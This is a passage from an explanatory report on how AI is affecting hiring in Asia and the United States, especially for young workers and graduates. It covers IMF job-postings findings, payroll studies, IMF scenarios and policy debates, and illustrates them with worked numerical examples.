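The higher pay for AI skills offsets little of the pay lost with the missing jobs. If 855 of the 900 jobs pay $1,000 a month and the 45 that require AI skills pay 6 percent more, the premium adds $2,700 to total monthly pay, compared with the $100,000 that the 100 missing jobs would have added.

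## Which workers and countries bear the decline?

A fall in job postings affects people looking for work before it affects those who have jobs. In the IMF's 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies, postings for occupations exposed to AI fell by nearly 10 percent relative to others, but the published accounts don't break that figure down by age or experience. The best evidence on age comes from American payrolls, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed ones. Poorer Asian countries with younger populations have fewer exposed jobs today, but they may still have more to lose because many of the jobs they need to create are exposed.

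A modest cut in openings can greatly reduce the hiring of beginners if employers keep hiring as many experienced people. Suppose employers in an occupation fill 150 openings a year, 90 with experienced people from other firms and 60 with beginners. If they post 10 percent fewer openings, or 135, and take the whole cut from beginners, they hire only 45 beginners, a drop of 25 percent.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

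*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms and run to September 2025. They count people who have jobs, so advertisements that never lead to a hire don't distort them.

From late 2022 to September 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 percent. The number of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent. In less exposed occupations, employment grew about as fast for young workers as for everyone else.

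The 16 percent figure comes from an event study that compares occupations within the same firm and month, so a company-wide hiring freeze doesn't affect the estimate. The paper also gives the estimate as 15 log points, which converts to a fall of about 14 percent (a rise of 15 log points would be 16 percent), so the headline figure may be slightly too high. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

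Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. It also held in occupations with many college graduates and in those with few, so poor schooling during the pandemic is unlikely to be the cause. In occupations with few graduates, the more exposed jobs fell behind for workers up to age 40, so experience seems to protect people less there.

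The timing is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure scores did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models came into wide use. However, in Cerina and colleagues' postings data, junior openings were already falling behind in 2021–22. Both findings could be right, because employment follows hiring with a delay, but then something other than ChatGPT started the decline. The payroll gap also appears in late 2022 and early 2023, so soon after ChatGPT's release that ChatGPT may not have caused it.

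The age groups are also hard to interpret because people move through them. Most people who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 were 26 or older by September 2025. A fall in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 therefore mainly shows that fewer beginners joined after them, and it could happen without any dismissals. A firm that recruited many graduates in the 2021 boom and fewer afterwards would also have fewer young programmers and more slightly older ones by 2025, even if it never used AI.

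Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records of what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly assists people. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew in occupations where AI was most often an assistant. This difference is difficult to explain by a boom and bust in graduate recruitment.

The paper suggests that AI would hurt beginners most because language models are good at codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books, which makes up much of what a new graduate has to offer. But employment can fall much further among young people than among their seniors even if AI is no better at young people's work, because more of them are recent hires. If a company cuts hiring by 15 percent at every age, then after three years nearly all its 22- to 25-year-olds will have joined since the cut, and there will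 be about 15 percent fewer of them. If a tenth of its staff in their forties leave each year, their number will be only about 4 percent lower.

Experienced people can stay in their current jobs when openings are scarce, but someone who has just left university can't. This may help reconcile the payroll figures with the French vacancies that Coface and the OEM studied, which fell about as much for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for beginners' jobs.

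Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that salary trends differed little by age or exposure to AI. People who got exposed jobs were paid much as before, and the decline hurt those who didn't get one.

Employers may also be asking more of junior hires. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, found that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to require senior skills such as leadership, according to Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI Tsunami hitting jobs* (2026). Such a posting still counts as an entry-level vacancy, though few school-leavers or graduates could fill it. The same article cites a survey by Cognizant and Pearson in which 85 percent of personnel managers in the United States, Britain and India still called entry-level roles essential. Firms need these roles to train future managers, but each firm can hope to hire people whom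 another has trained.

### South Korea's missing young workers

The clearest Asian figures on age come from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. According to Lee, the bank calculated that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs in July 2025 than in July 2022, and that 98.6 percent of the loss was in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose by 209,000 over the same period.

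The two changes nearly cancel out. But the number of jobs held by young people would have dropped even if their chances of finding work had stayed the same, because South Korea has far fewer young people than it used to. Births fell from more than 700,000 a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 500,000 in the late 2000s. In the three years the bank studied, three large birth cohorts passed the age of 30 and three small ones reached 15. The job figures therefore don't by themselves show that employers used AI to replace young staff while keeping older ones.

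A shrinking population explains less well why the job losses were concentrated in exposed industries. If those industries hypothetically employed 60 percent of young workers, roughly 60 percent of the losses should have occurred there and the rest elsewhere. The bank's figures imply that other industries lost only about 3,000 jobs. Something was keeping young people out of the exposed industries in particular.

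AI is one possible cause. Another is the end of the pandemic hiring boom, since the comparison starts in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The bank also measures exposure by industry rather than occupation, so a software company's receptionists and drivers count as exposed, while an accounts clerk at a building firm may not. Lee reports that South Korean experts dispute both the causal claim and the way the bank measured exposure.

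The figures for people in their fifties are even weaker evidence. Many Koreans work longer than their parents did, which would raise employment at that age regardless of what happened to younger workers. An employer may also keep a 55-year-old manager without giving them work that a graduate would have done.

### Few people change occupation

The IMF's economists found no shift of workers into less exposed occupations, where they could escape the weak hiring in exposed ones. About 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, Lee reports.

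Workers can change occupations without changing the share who are in exposed ones. In a country with 1,000 workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in the rest, 50 people in each group would change occupation every year at a rate of 5 percent. If they chose their next occupation without regard to AI, about 25 would move in each direction, and both groups would still have 1,000 workers. Even if nobody moved into exposed occupations, moving a tenth of the exposed workers out at 25 a year would take four years.

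Lee considers this lack of movement the greatest danger in the IMF's findings, because people employers no longer hire will stay stuck. That reading of the number may be too gloomy, since someone who already works as an accountant has little reason to leave when postings for accountants fall. Retraining is expensive, and many jobs less exposed to AI pay less.

The 5 percent figure also excludes the people most likely to adjust. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst but takes a job in a café hasn't changed occupation, because they had no earlier one. Whole generations could move into less exposed work this way without raising the figure.

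Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, quotes Georgieva as saying that young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs are "now serving coffee in Starbucks". She thought AI's net effect on jobs was positive, but added that service jobs don't pay much. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI's effect to that of growing world trade, which brought an overall gain even though many millions of people lost their livelihoods.

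American data offer only mild support for the idea that AI is pushing graduates into coffee-shop jobs. In the second quarter of 2026, 42 percent of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree, and 5.6 percent were unemployed, according to New York Fed figures reported in Human Resources Director. The 42 percent was up slightly, but that share has been around 40 percent or higher for most of the past three decades, including long before ChatGPT.

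### The jobs that young economies still have to create

Current jobs are less exposed to AI in Asia's developing economies than in its advanced ones. But according to Lee, the IMF warns in its chapter that for countries with young populations, such as India, Indonesia and the Philippines, the jobs they must create are more exposed than the ones they already have.

A farmer's daughter in Indonesia doesn't usually want to farm. In earlier decades she might have found work sewing shirts or assembling radios, as millions did in South Korea and then China. Factories now use more machinery and fewer people, and trade barriers make it harder to grow by exporting, as Neo (2026) notes in *IMF's Krishna Srinivasan on Asia Pacific economic outlook*. That leaves services, and the better-paid service jobs are in offices, where AI is most capable.

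The IMF estimates that about 150 million jobs will be needed over ten years. Lee gives this figure for Asia and the Pacific, but Bangkokbiznews gives it for developing Asia.

Suppose half of these 150 million jobs would be in exposed occupations, and employers create 10 percent fewer of those. The shortfall would be 7.5 million jobs, or 5 percent of what the region needs. If only a quarter of the new jobs were exposed, as is true of today's jobs, the shortfall would be half as large. This example shows why a country's present exposure is a poor guide to its risk, but it isn't a forecast, because it treats the IMF's relative decline as an actual loss.

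Young economies may also gain less from AI that assists workers. Hennig and Khan note that Asia's emerging economies have relatively few jobs in which AI could make workers more productive. For example, a district with one doctor for thousands of patients has fewer doctors who could use a better diagnostic tool than a hospital in Singapore does.

Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, told the Bangkok meetings that 1.2 billion young people in the developing world would reach working age over the coming decade, against a projected 420 million new jobs, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). Some of the other 780 million will study or care for their families, and many of the rest will do informal work because they can't afford not to work, so the difference isn't a forecast of unemployment. The gap comes mainly from birth rates and slow growth,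 but AI could widen it by reducing the number of new jobs.

### Graduates who were already waiting

In much of Asia, graduates struggled to find suitable work before AI could have affected hiring. *Graduating into Uncertainty* (Jacques, 2026), an article in the IMF's magazine, cites IMF research that youth unemployment in the region is often highest among the best educated.

| Place | Group | Share | Reported by |
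|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | All aged 15–24 | 3.9% unemployed | Jacques |
| Thailand | Aged 15–24 with post-secondary education | 13.2% unemployed | Jacques |
| Bangladesh | Most educated young people | About 36% jobless | Jacques |
| Sri Lanka | Most educated young people | 43% jobless | Jacques |
| Some emerging Asian economies | Graduates | Close to 30% unemployed | Lee |
| Philippines | Graduates | About 70% in jobs that need no degree | Lee |

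The rows aren't a ranking because they cover different groups and use different definitions. Where few people go to university, a high rate can also represent a small number of people. Unemployment also depends partly on who can afford to go without work. A graduate whose parents can pay the bills may wait for a job in a bank or a ministry, while a labourer's son takes whatever work there is. Most graduates in the Philippines seem to have stopped waiting for the jobs they want.

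These figures show that a fall in office hiring would lengthen the already long queue of Asian graduates seeking jobs, but they don't show that AI has harmed them. If 100 people graduate each year and employers have 90 suitable openings a year, 10 people are left over after the first year. In the second year, 110 people compete for 90 openings. By the fifth year, 140 people compete and 50 are left over. The queue grows every year even though the number of openings stays the same. In practice, many would give up and take other work, which would move them from the unemployment figures into a row like the Philippine one.

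Jacques reports that an ILO study from July found generative AI could affect the work of nearly 80 million people in Southeast Asia, with little evidence so far of widespread job losses. Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean* describes a report in which nearly one in four workers in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, could be affected, with women and young people expected to suffer most. Women hold a large share of clerical jobs, which rank high on nearly every measure of exposure to AI. However, these are estimates of whose work AI could change, and the IMF's published October results contain no separate figures for women.

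### Ageing economies and their shortage of workers

In Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore, by contrast, more people will retire than start work. Georgieva said in Bangkok that AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforce, provided countries across the region adopt it evenly, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

If a country's workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, it will have about 9.6 percent fewer workers after ten years. Each remaining worker would have to produce about 10.6 percent more to keep total output level, which means productivity growth of roughly 1 percent a year. The gains from AI would not need to be extraordinary to supply much of that growth.

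AI isn't always good at the jobs that are short of workers. An ageing country needs carers, nurses, builders and bus drivers, and a language model can't lift a patient out of bed. If AI saves labour in banks while nursing homes are short of staff, the shortage ends only when people who would have worked in banks go into care. According to the IMF's evidence, the 5 percent of workers who change occupation each year are not moving in that direction.

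South Korea shows how a country can be short of workers and still have too few openings for young people. According to the IMF's chapter, ageing societies will benefit from AI only if they manage the short-term disruption well, and Lee argues that South Korea is the obvious test. If its employers cope with the shortage by hiring fewer beginners, he writes, the country gains but young people are worse off. Employers would also be harmed later, because a firm that trains no junior accountants in 2026 will have trouble finding senior ones in 2036, when many of its present staff have retired.

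South Korea's semiconductor exports also expose it to a fall in global demand for AI. Sonali Jain-Chandra, deputy director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, warned that such a fall would hurt the economy, which depends increasingly on its technology sector, according to China Daily. Young Koreans could therefore lose out if AI reduces office hiring or if demand for AI drops.

### Tharman and Banga in Bangkok

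Panellists disagreed on 12 October about how far the loss of first jobs will spread. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who co-chairs the World Bank's advisory council on jobs, said there was already evidence of less hiring on "the first rung" of employment. He said the decline was clearest at technology companies but increasingly visible "across the board in the US and elsewhere", according to AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026). He added that American demand for graduates had fallen for the first time in a century and that the extra pay they earn had shrunk significantly.

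In *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*, a report in Singapore's Straits Times (Tham, 2026), Tharman argued that a graduate who waits a year for a job loses skills and trust in the future, and then has to compete with the next year's graduates. He said growth alone won't solve this, because China and India are growing well but creating few jobs. He expects AI to widen the gap between growth and job creation if governments stay passive.

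Banga was less worried about developing countries. Tham reports that he expects some job disruption, especially in developed countries. ThaiPublica (2026), a Thai news site, quotes him as saying that job losses from large language models in emerging markets are possible but not yet proven. He was more interested in "small AI", cheap applications built for local languages and budgets. One being developed in India would let a farmer who can't read point a phone at a diseased plant and find out how to treat it.

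Banga and Tharman were partly talking about different things, since Banga's "not proven" referred to job losses and Tharman was describing openings that never appear. The World Bank's own study of South Asia found a sudden drop in postings for jobs exposed to AI, which is close to what Tharman fears, although AI may not explain all of the drop.

Tharman's evidence is mostly American, and the American evidence is disputed. The small effect the IMF found in low-income Asia also supports Banga's caution. On present data, that caution is reasonable for countries where most people farm or trade in the street. It is less convincing for the Philippines or the cities of India, where many graduates work for foreign customers. If an American insurer starts answering its customers with AI, a call centre in Manila loses the contract even if no Philippine employer has adopted AI.

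Banga said that developing countries should create jobs in farming, construction, health care, tourism and manufacturing instead of relying on outsourced work, Tham reports. That would make them less vulnerable to losing work from abroad. It would do less for graduates already waiting for jobs, since better crop advice may raise farmers' incomes without creating jobs for accountants.

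## What does the IMF expect next, and what does it advise?

According to Business Standard, the IMF cautions in its chapter on Asia against assuming that the danger has passed because the decline has ended. Its economists also made a projection and described three scenarios for what comes next. They mainly advise training people, helping them change occupations and spreading AI to more firms.

The IMF's forecasts are much less certain than the finding they are based on, which is the relative decline of nearly 10 percent in 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies. Some of its advice also doesn't fit that finding well.

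### What if AI also affects the less exposed jobs?

Lee reports that the IMF's projection assumes AI has no effect on occupations less exposed to it, and that the IMF calls this assumption conservative. He doesn't give the projection's inputs, the years it covers or its result, but an invented example shows how much the assumption could matter.

Suppose again that exposed occupations would account for 40 percent of postings without AI, so that a 10 percent shortfall among them lowers the total by 4 percent. If AI also changes postings for less exposed occupations by a proportion *u*, and the gap between the two groups stays the same, postings for exposed occupations must shift by that proportion too:

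*change in total postings = (1 + u) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) − 1*

| AI's effect on less exposed occupations (*u*) | Effect on exposed occupations | Effect on all postings |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | −11.8% | −5.9% |
| 0 (the IMF's assumption) | −10% | −4% |
| +2% | −8.2% | −2.1% |
| +4.2% | −6.2% | 0 |

If AI also reduces hiring in less exposed occupations, this assumption makes the projection understate the loss. There are some signs of this in France, where the slowdown in vacancies has gradually spread to more occupations.

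But AI could also increase hiring in less exposed occupations. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would compound to about 5 percent more output. People with higher incomes eat out more and build bigger houses, which creates work for cooks and bricklayers. In that case the projection would be too pessimistic. But her figure is also a forecast, and it covers output rather than jobs, so it can't be used to tell whether the projection is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

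### Three scenarios

Lee describes each of the IMF's scenarios only briefly and reports no probabilities or dates, so any account of how they would unfold is partly inference.

In the slow scenario, constraints hold AI back, likely including some that Georgieva mentions. Many economies need more power plants and grids to run AI, and advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries, according to the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. A provincial bank with an unreliable internet connection and nobody who can link a model to its records will keep hiring clerks, however good the model is. As these obstacles disappeared, hiring for exposed jobs would weaken a little each year.

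If this is happening, the share of firms asking for AI skills should rise slowly from about 6 percent in the IMF's 40 million postings, and the gap in postings should widen most where that share rises fastest. If the gap stays flat even there, the decline is more likely to be over.

In the fast scenario, the effects on workers show up all at once in the next recession. Firms might wait that long because reorganising is cheaper when business is bad. A hypothetical freight company could use AI to process its bookings with 80 clerks instead of 100, saving $400,000 a year at $20,000 a clerk. Its managers count only two years of savings, $800,000, because they expect to replace the software after that. In a good year the change would cost $1 million in severance pay and in customers lost while staff learn the new system, so the managers keep all 100 clerks. In a recession there are fewer bookings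 to mishandle, so the cost drops to $500,000 and the managers go ahead, even though the software hasn't improved.

Managers also get less blame for layoffs when every company is making them. Most of the routine office and factory jobs that American employers cut between the mid-1980s and the 2010s disappeared during recessions, and few came back in the recoveries.

Lee considers this the most realistic of the three scenarios. But firms can leave vacancies unfilled at any time, so the cuts they may be delaying until a recession are mostly dismissals of existing staff. Much of that wouldn't show up in job postings, so economists would need figures on dismissals and unemployment by occupation to detect it.

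Every recession lowers postings, so the clearest evidence would come during the recovery. Suppose employers post 90 jobs exposed to AI for every 100 less exposed jobs before a recession, and 64 for every 80 at its worst. The gap has then grown from 10 to 20 percent. If postings for the less exposed jobs recover to 100 and those for exposed jobs only to 80, the gap has stayed at 20 percent. If postings for exposed jobs also recover to their earlier level of 90, the wider gap was part of an ordinary slump.

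The IMF expects growth in Asia to slow from 4.8 percent in 2026 to 4.4 percent in 2027, according to Lee, but it doesn't forecast a recession. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026) names the energy shock from the Iran war, a correction in the AI boom and rising global bond yields as the main risks to that forecast. A recession that began with a collapse in AI investment would be a confusing test of the fast scenario. Employers would have a reason to cut staff, but AI companies short of money might raise their prices or slow their development.

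Lee doesn't define the third, more disruptive scenario, but the IMF's policy questions about it suggest that AI would do most of the work in many occupations and a few companies would collect the gains. Georgieva gave a similar warning in Bangkok, saying that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

An employer who gives an analyst an AI system still needs the analyst to choose the problem and check the answer. If AI could do those things too, skill in using it would be worth little. Postings that ask for AI skills would then start to fall, firms that adopt AI would no longer hire faster than other firms, and wages would shrink as a share of national income. The gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations would be a poor guide to this change, because it might narrow if AI also began to replace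 people in less exposed occupations.

### What the IMF advises

The IMF urges governments in the region to promote good jobs, help workers learn relevant skills and make it easier for them to change jobs, according to China Daily. webindia123 reports that the IMF also recommends education reform, digital infrastructure and stronger labour-market institutions. Much of this advice predates the hiring figures. In January 2025, Hennig and Khan recommended education, retraining combined with safety nets, and support for displaced workers moving to new roles.

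The case for education rests on the finding that employers increasingly want people who can use AI, and on the IMF's warning that AI could worsen the mismatch between graduates' skills and firms' needs. Krishna Srinivasan said at the launch that Southeast Asian countries should improve their workers' skills and make sure education supports lifelong learning. Ximena Lincolao, Chile's science minister, argued in Bangkok against treating study as something people finish before they start work, Liu reports. She wanted closer links between vocational training, apprenticeships and universities.

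Following this advice with narrow courses would be risky, because a syllabus built around prompt engineering in 2026 may be out of date before its first students graduate. Advertised pay in six Asia-Pacific economies also suggests that many people would gain more from general digital skills than from AI skills alone.

The advice on digital infrastructure responds to a different finding, that AI has had little effect on job postings in low-income Asia. If that is because few firms there can use AI, their workers are missing its benefits as well as its harms. Better internet connections and more reliable power would bring both, so a government that invests in them should expect hiring for office jobs to weaken sooner.

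The argument for helping smaller firms adopt AI is that, in the IMF's job postings data, firms that adopted it increased their hiring faster than others. Srinivasan urged governments to adopt AI and to spread it across industries and parts of the population. Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP, but in developing economies nearly all of that value comes from a small group of professionals.

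Participants in Bangkok called for cheaper AI for small businesses, startups and universities. Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, described Nokrasip, an assistant inside mobile wallet apps that helps nearly 1 million small merchants manage stock and calculate profits. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Better Jobs in East Asia and Pacific* (2026) identifies accessible tools adapted to local needs as the greatest immediate opportunity for many countries.

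Such tools are better at raising incomes than at creating office jobs. A shopkeeper who runs out of rice less often will earn more, but is unlikely to hire an accountant. In Denmark, the small firms that adopted AI hired less than their earlier growth would have predicted.

Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president, wants governments to encourage companies that start with one person and may later hire others. He pointed to an alliance in China's Zhejiang province that offers such companies AI models and professional services. This approach will suit experienced programmers better than graduates who have never had a client.

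Of the recommendations, social protection fits the hiring figures least well. Georgieva recommends keeping unemployment insurance and expanding active labour-market programmes, which include training and help with finding work. Unemployment insurance usually pays people who have lost a job after contributing for some time. The IMF's finding is about jobs that employers don't advertise, and many of the people who miss out on those jobs have never contributed. Informal workers generally have no such insurance either. Unemployment insurance would matter far more in the fast scenario, in which firms dismiss existing staff.

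A subsidy for hiring new graduates would address the present problem more directly, and Tharman's call for incentives to employers could include one. But some employers would collect the subsidy for graduates they planned to hire anyway. Lee suggests supporting firms that combine entry-level hiring with AI training.

Georgieva also wants tax systems that neither favour nor impede automation too much. Suppose a clerk earns $20,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $22,000. The employer keeps the clerk. But if the employer must also pay social contributions of 15 percent on the wage, the clerk costs $23,000 and the software becomes cheaper, even though it uses more resources.

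### The case against relying on retraining

The main objection to retraining, made in Business Standard's editorial of 2 November, is that few workers change occupation. The newspaper reports that the IMF studied 65 million career histories, a separate source from the job postings, and found that only about 5 percent of workers switch in a year. It argues that retraining is therefore not an automatic solution, and that workers also need accessible courses, institutional support and openings in occupations where demand is growing.

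The need for openings is the hardest part of this objection to answer. If a city retrains 1,000 office clerks as care assistants but its nursing homes have only 300 vacancies, at most 300 more people can work as care assistants. When a retrained clerk gets one of those jobs, someone else may miss out. An evaluation that followed only the clerks would count that hire as a success.

The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems, because it measures only how often people change occupations under present conditions. People may stay because they can't afford six months without pay, in which case a course with a living allowance could help many of them switch. Lee proposes similar support, which would cover part of the income people lose when they leave exposed work for less exposed work.

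Neither the editorial nor Lee's account of the chapter cites an evaluation of a retraining programme. In a convincing evaluation, researchers would choose trainees by lottery and check whether other job seekers in the same area did worse.

The ILO (2026) is more optimistic about what governments can achieve. Its economist Christian Viegelahn said that outcomes for workers will depend more on policies that prepare workers, firms and institutions than on exposure to AI alone. That hope is reasonable, but it assumes that governments know which policies work.

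Governments will also have to pay for these measures. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce income from work and erode the tax base, while many governments already have high debts. For example, if a country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, it loses $100 million in revenue when $1 billion moves from wages to profits, just as more people need help.

### Questions left open for the disruptive scenario

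According to Lee, the IMF raises several questions for the disruptive scenario but leaves them unanswered. They concern competition policy, workers' rights over their know-how, the taxation of AI profits, and sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country can run under its own control.

Competition policy matters because a few companies could charge high prices for AI once other firms cannot operate without it. Georgieva describes the industry as highly concentrated. The large data-centre companies invest in the laboratories that develop the leading models, and those laboratories buy computing capacity from them. A regulator could try to keep rival suppliers in business, though training the best models is so expensive that there may never be many of them.

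The question about know-how arises when firms train AI on their employees' work. For example, an insurer might train a model on the case notes of an adjuster who has spent twenty years learning to recognise false claims. The model then does much of the checking that new adjusters used to do. The insurer can argue that it paid for the notes, while the adjuster can argue that her salary paid for deciding claims, not for training her replacement. If she had a right to payment, the amount would be hard to calculate, because the model may learn from thousands of adjusters and no single person's notes make much difference. Unions could instead negotiate a share for all of them, but few workers in much of Asia belong to a union.

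Business Standard argues that governments may have to revisit tax and welfare policies if a handful of firms receive most of the gains from AI. Many Asian countries would find those gains hard to tax. If a bank in Manila replaces analysts with a model rented from an American company, the Philippines loses the income tax on their salaries, and much of the profit from the model may be taxable only in the United States. This is one argument for sovereign AI, and the newspaper wants India to build its own infrastructure, data and expertise while keeping access to the best foreign models. But a domestic model that is much worse than foreign ones would earn little profit to tax, and firms that had to use it would miss some of the productivity gains AI could bring.
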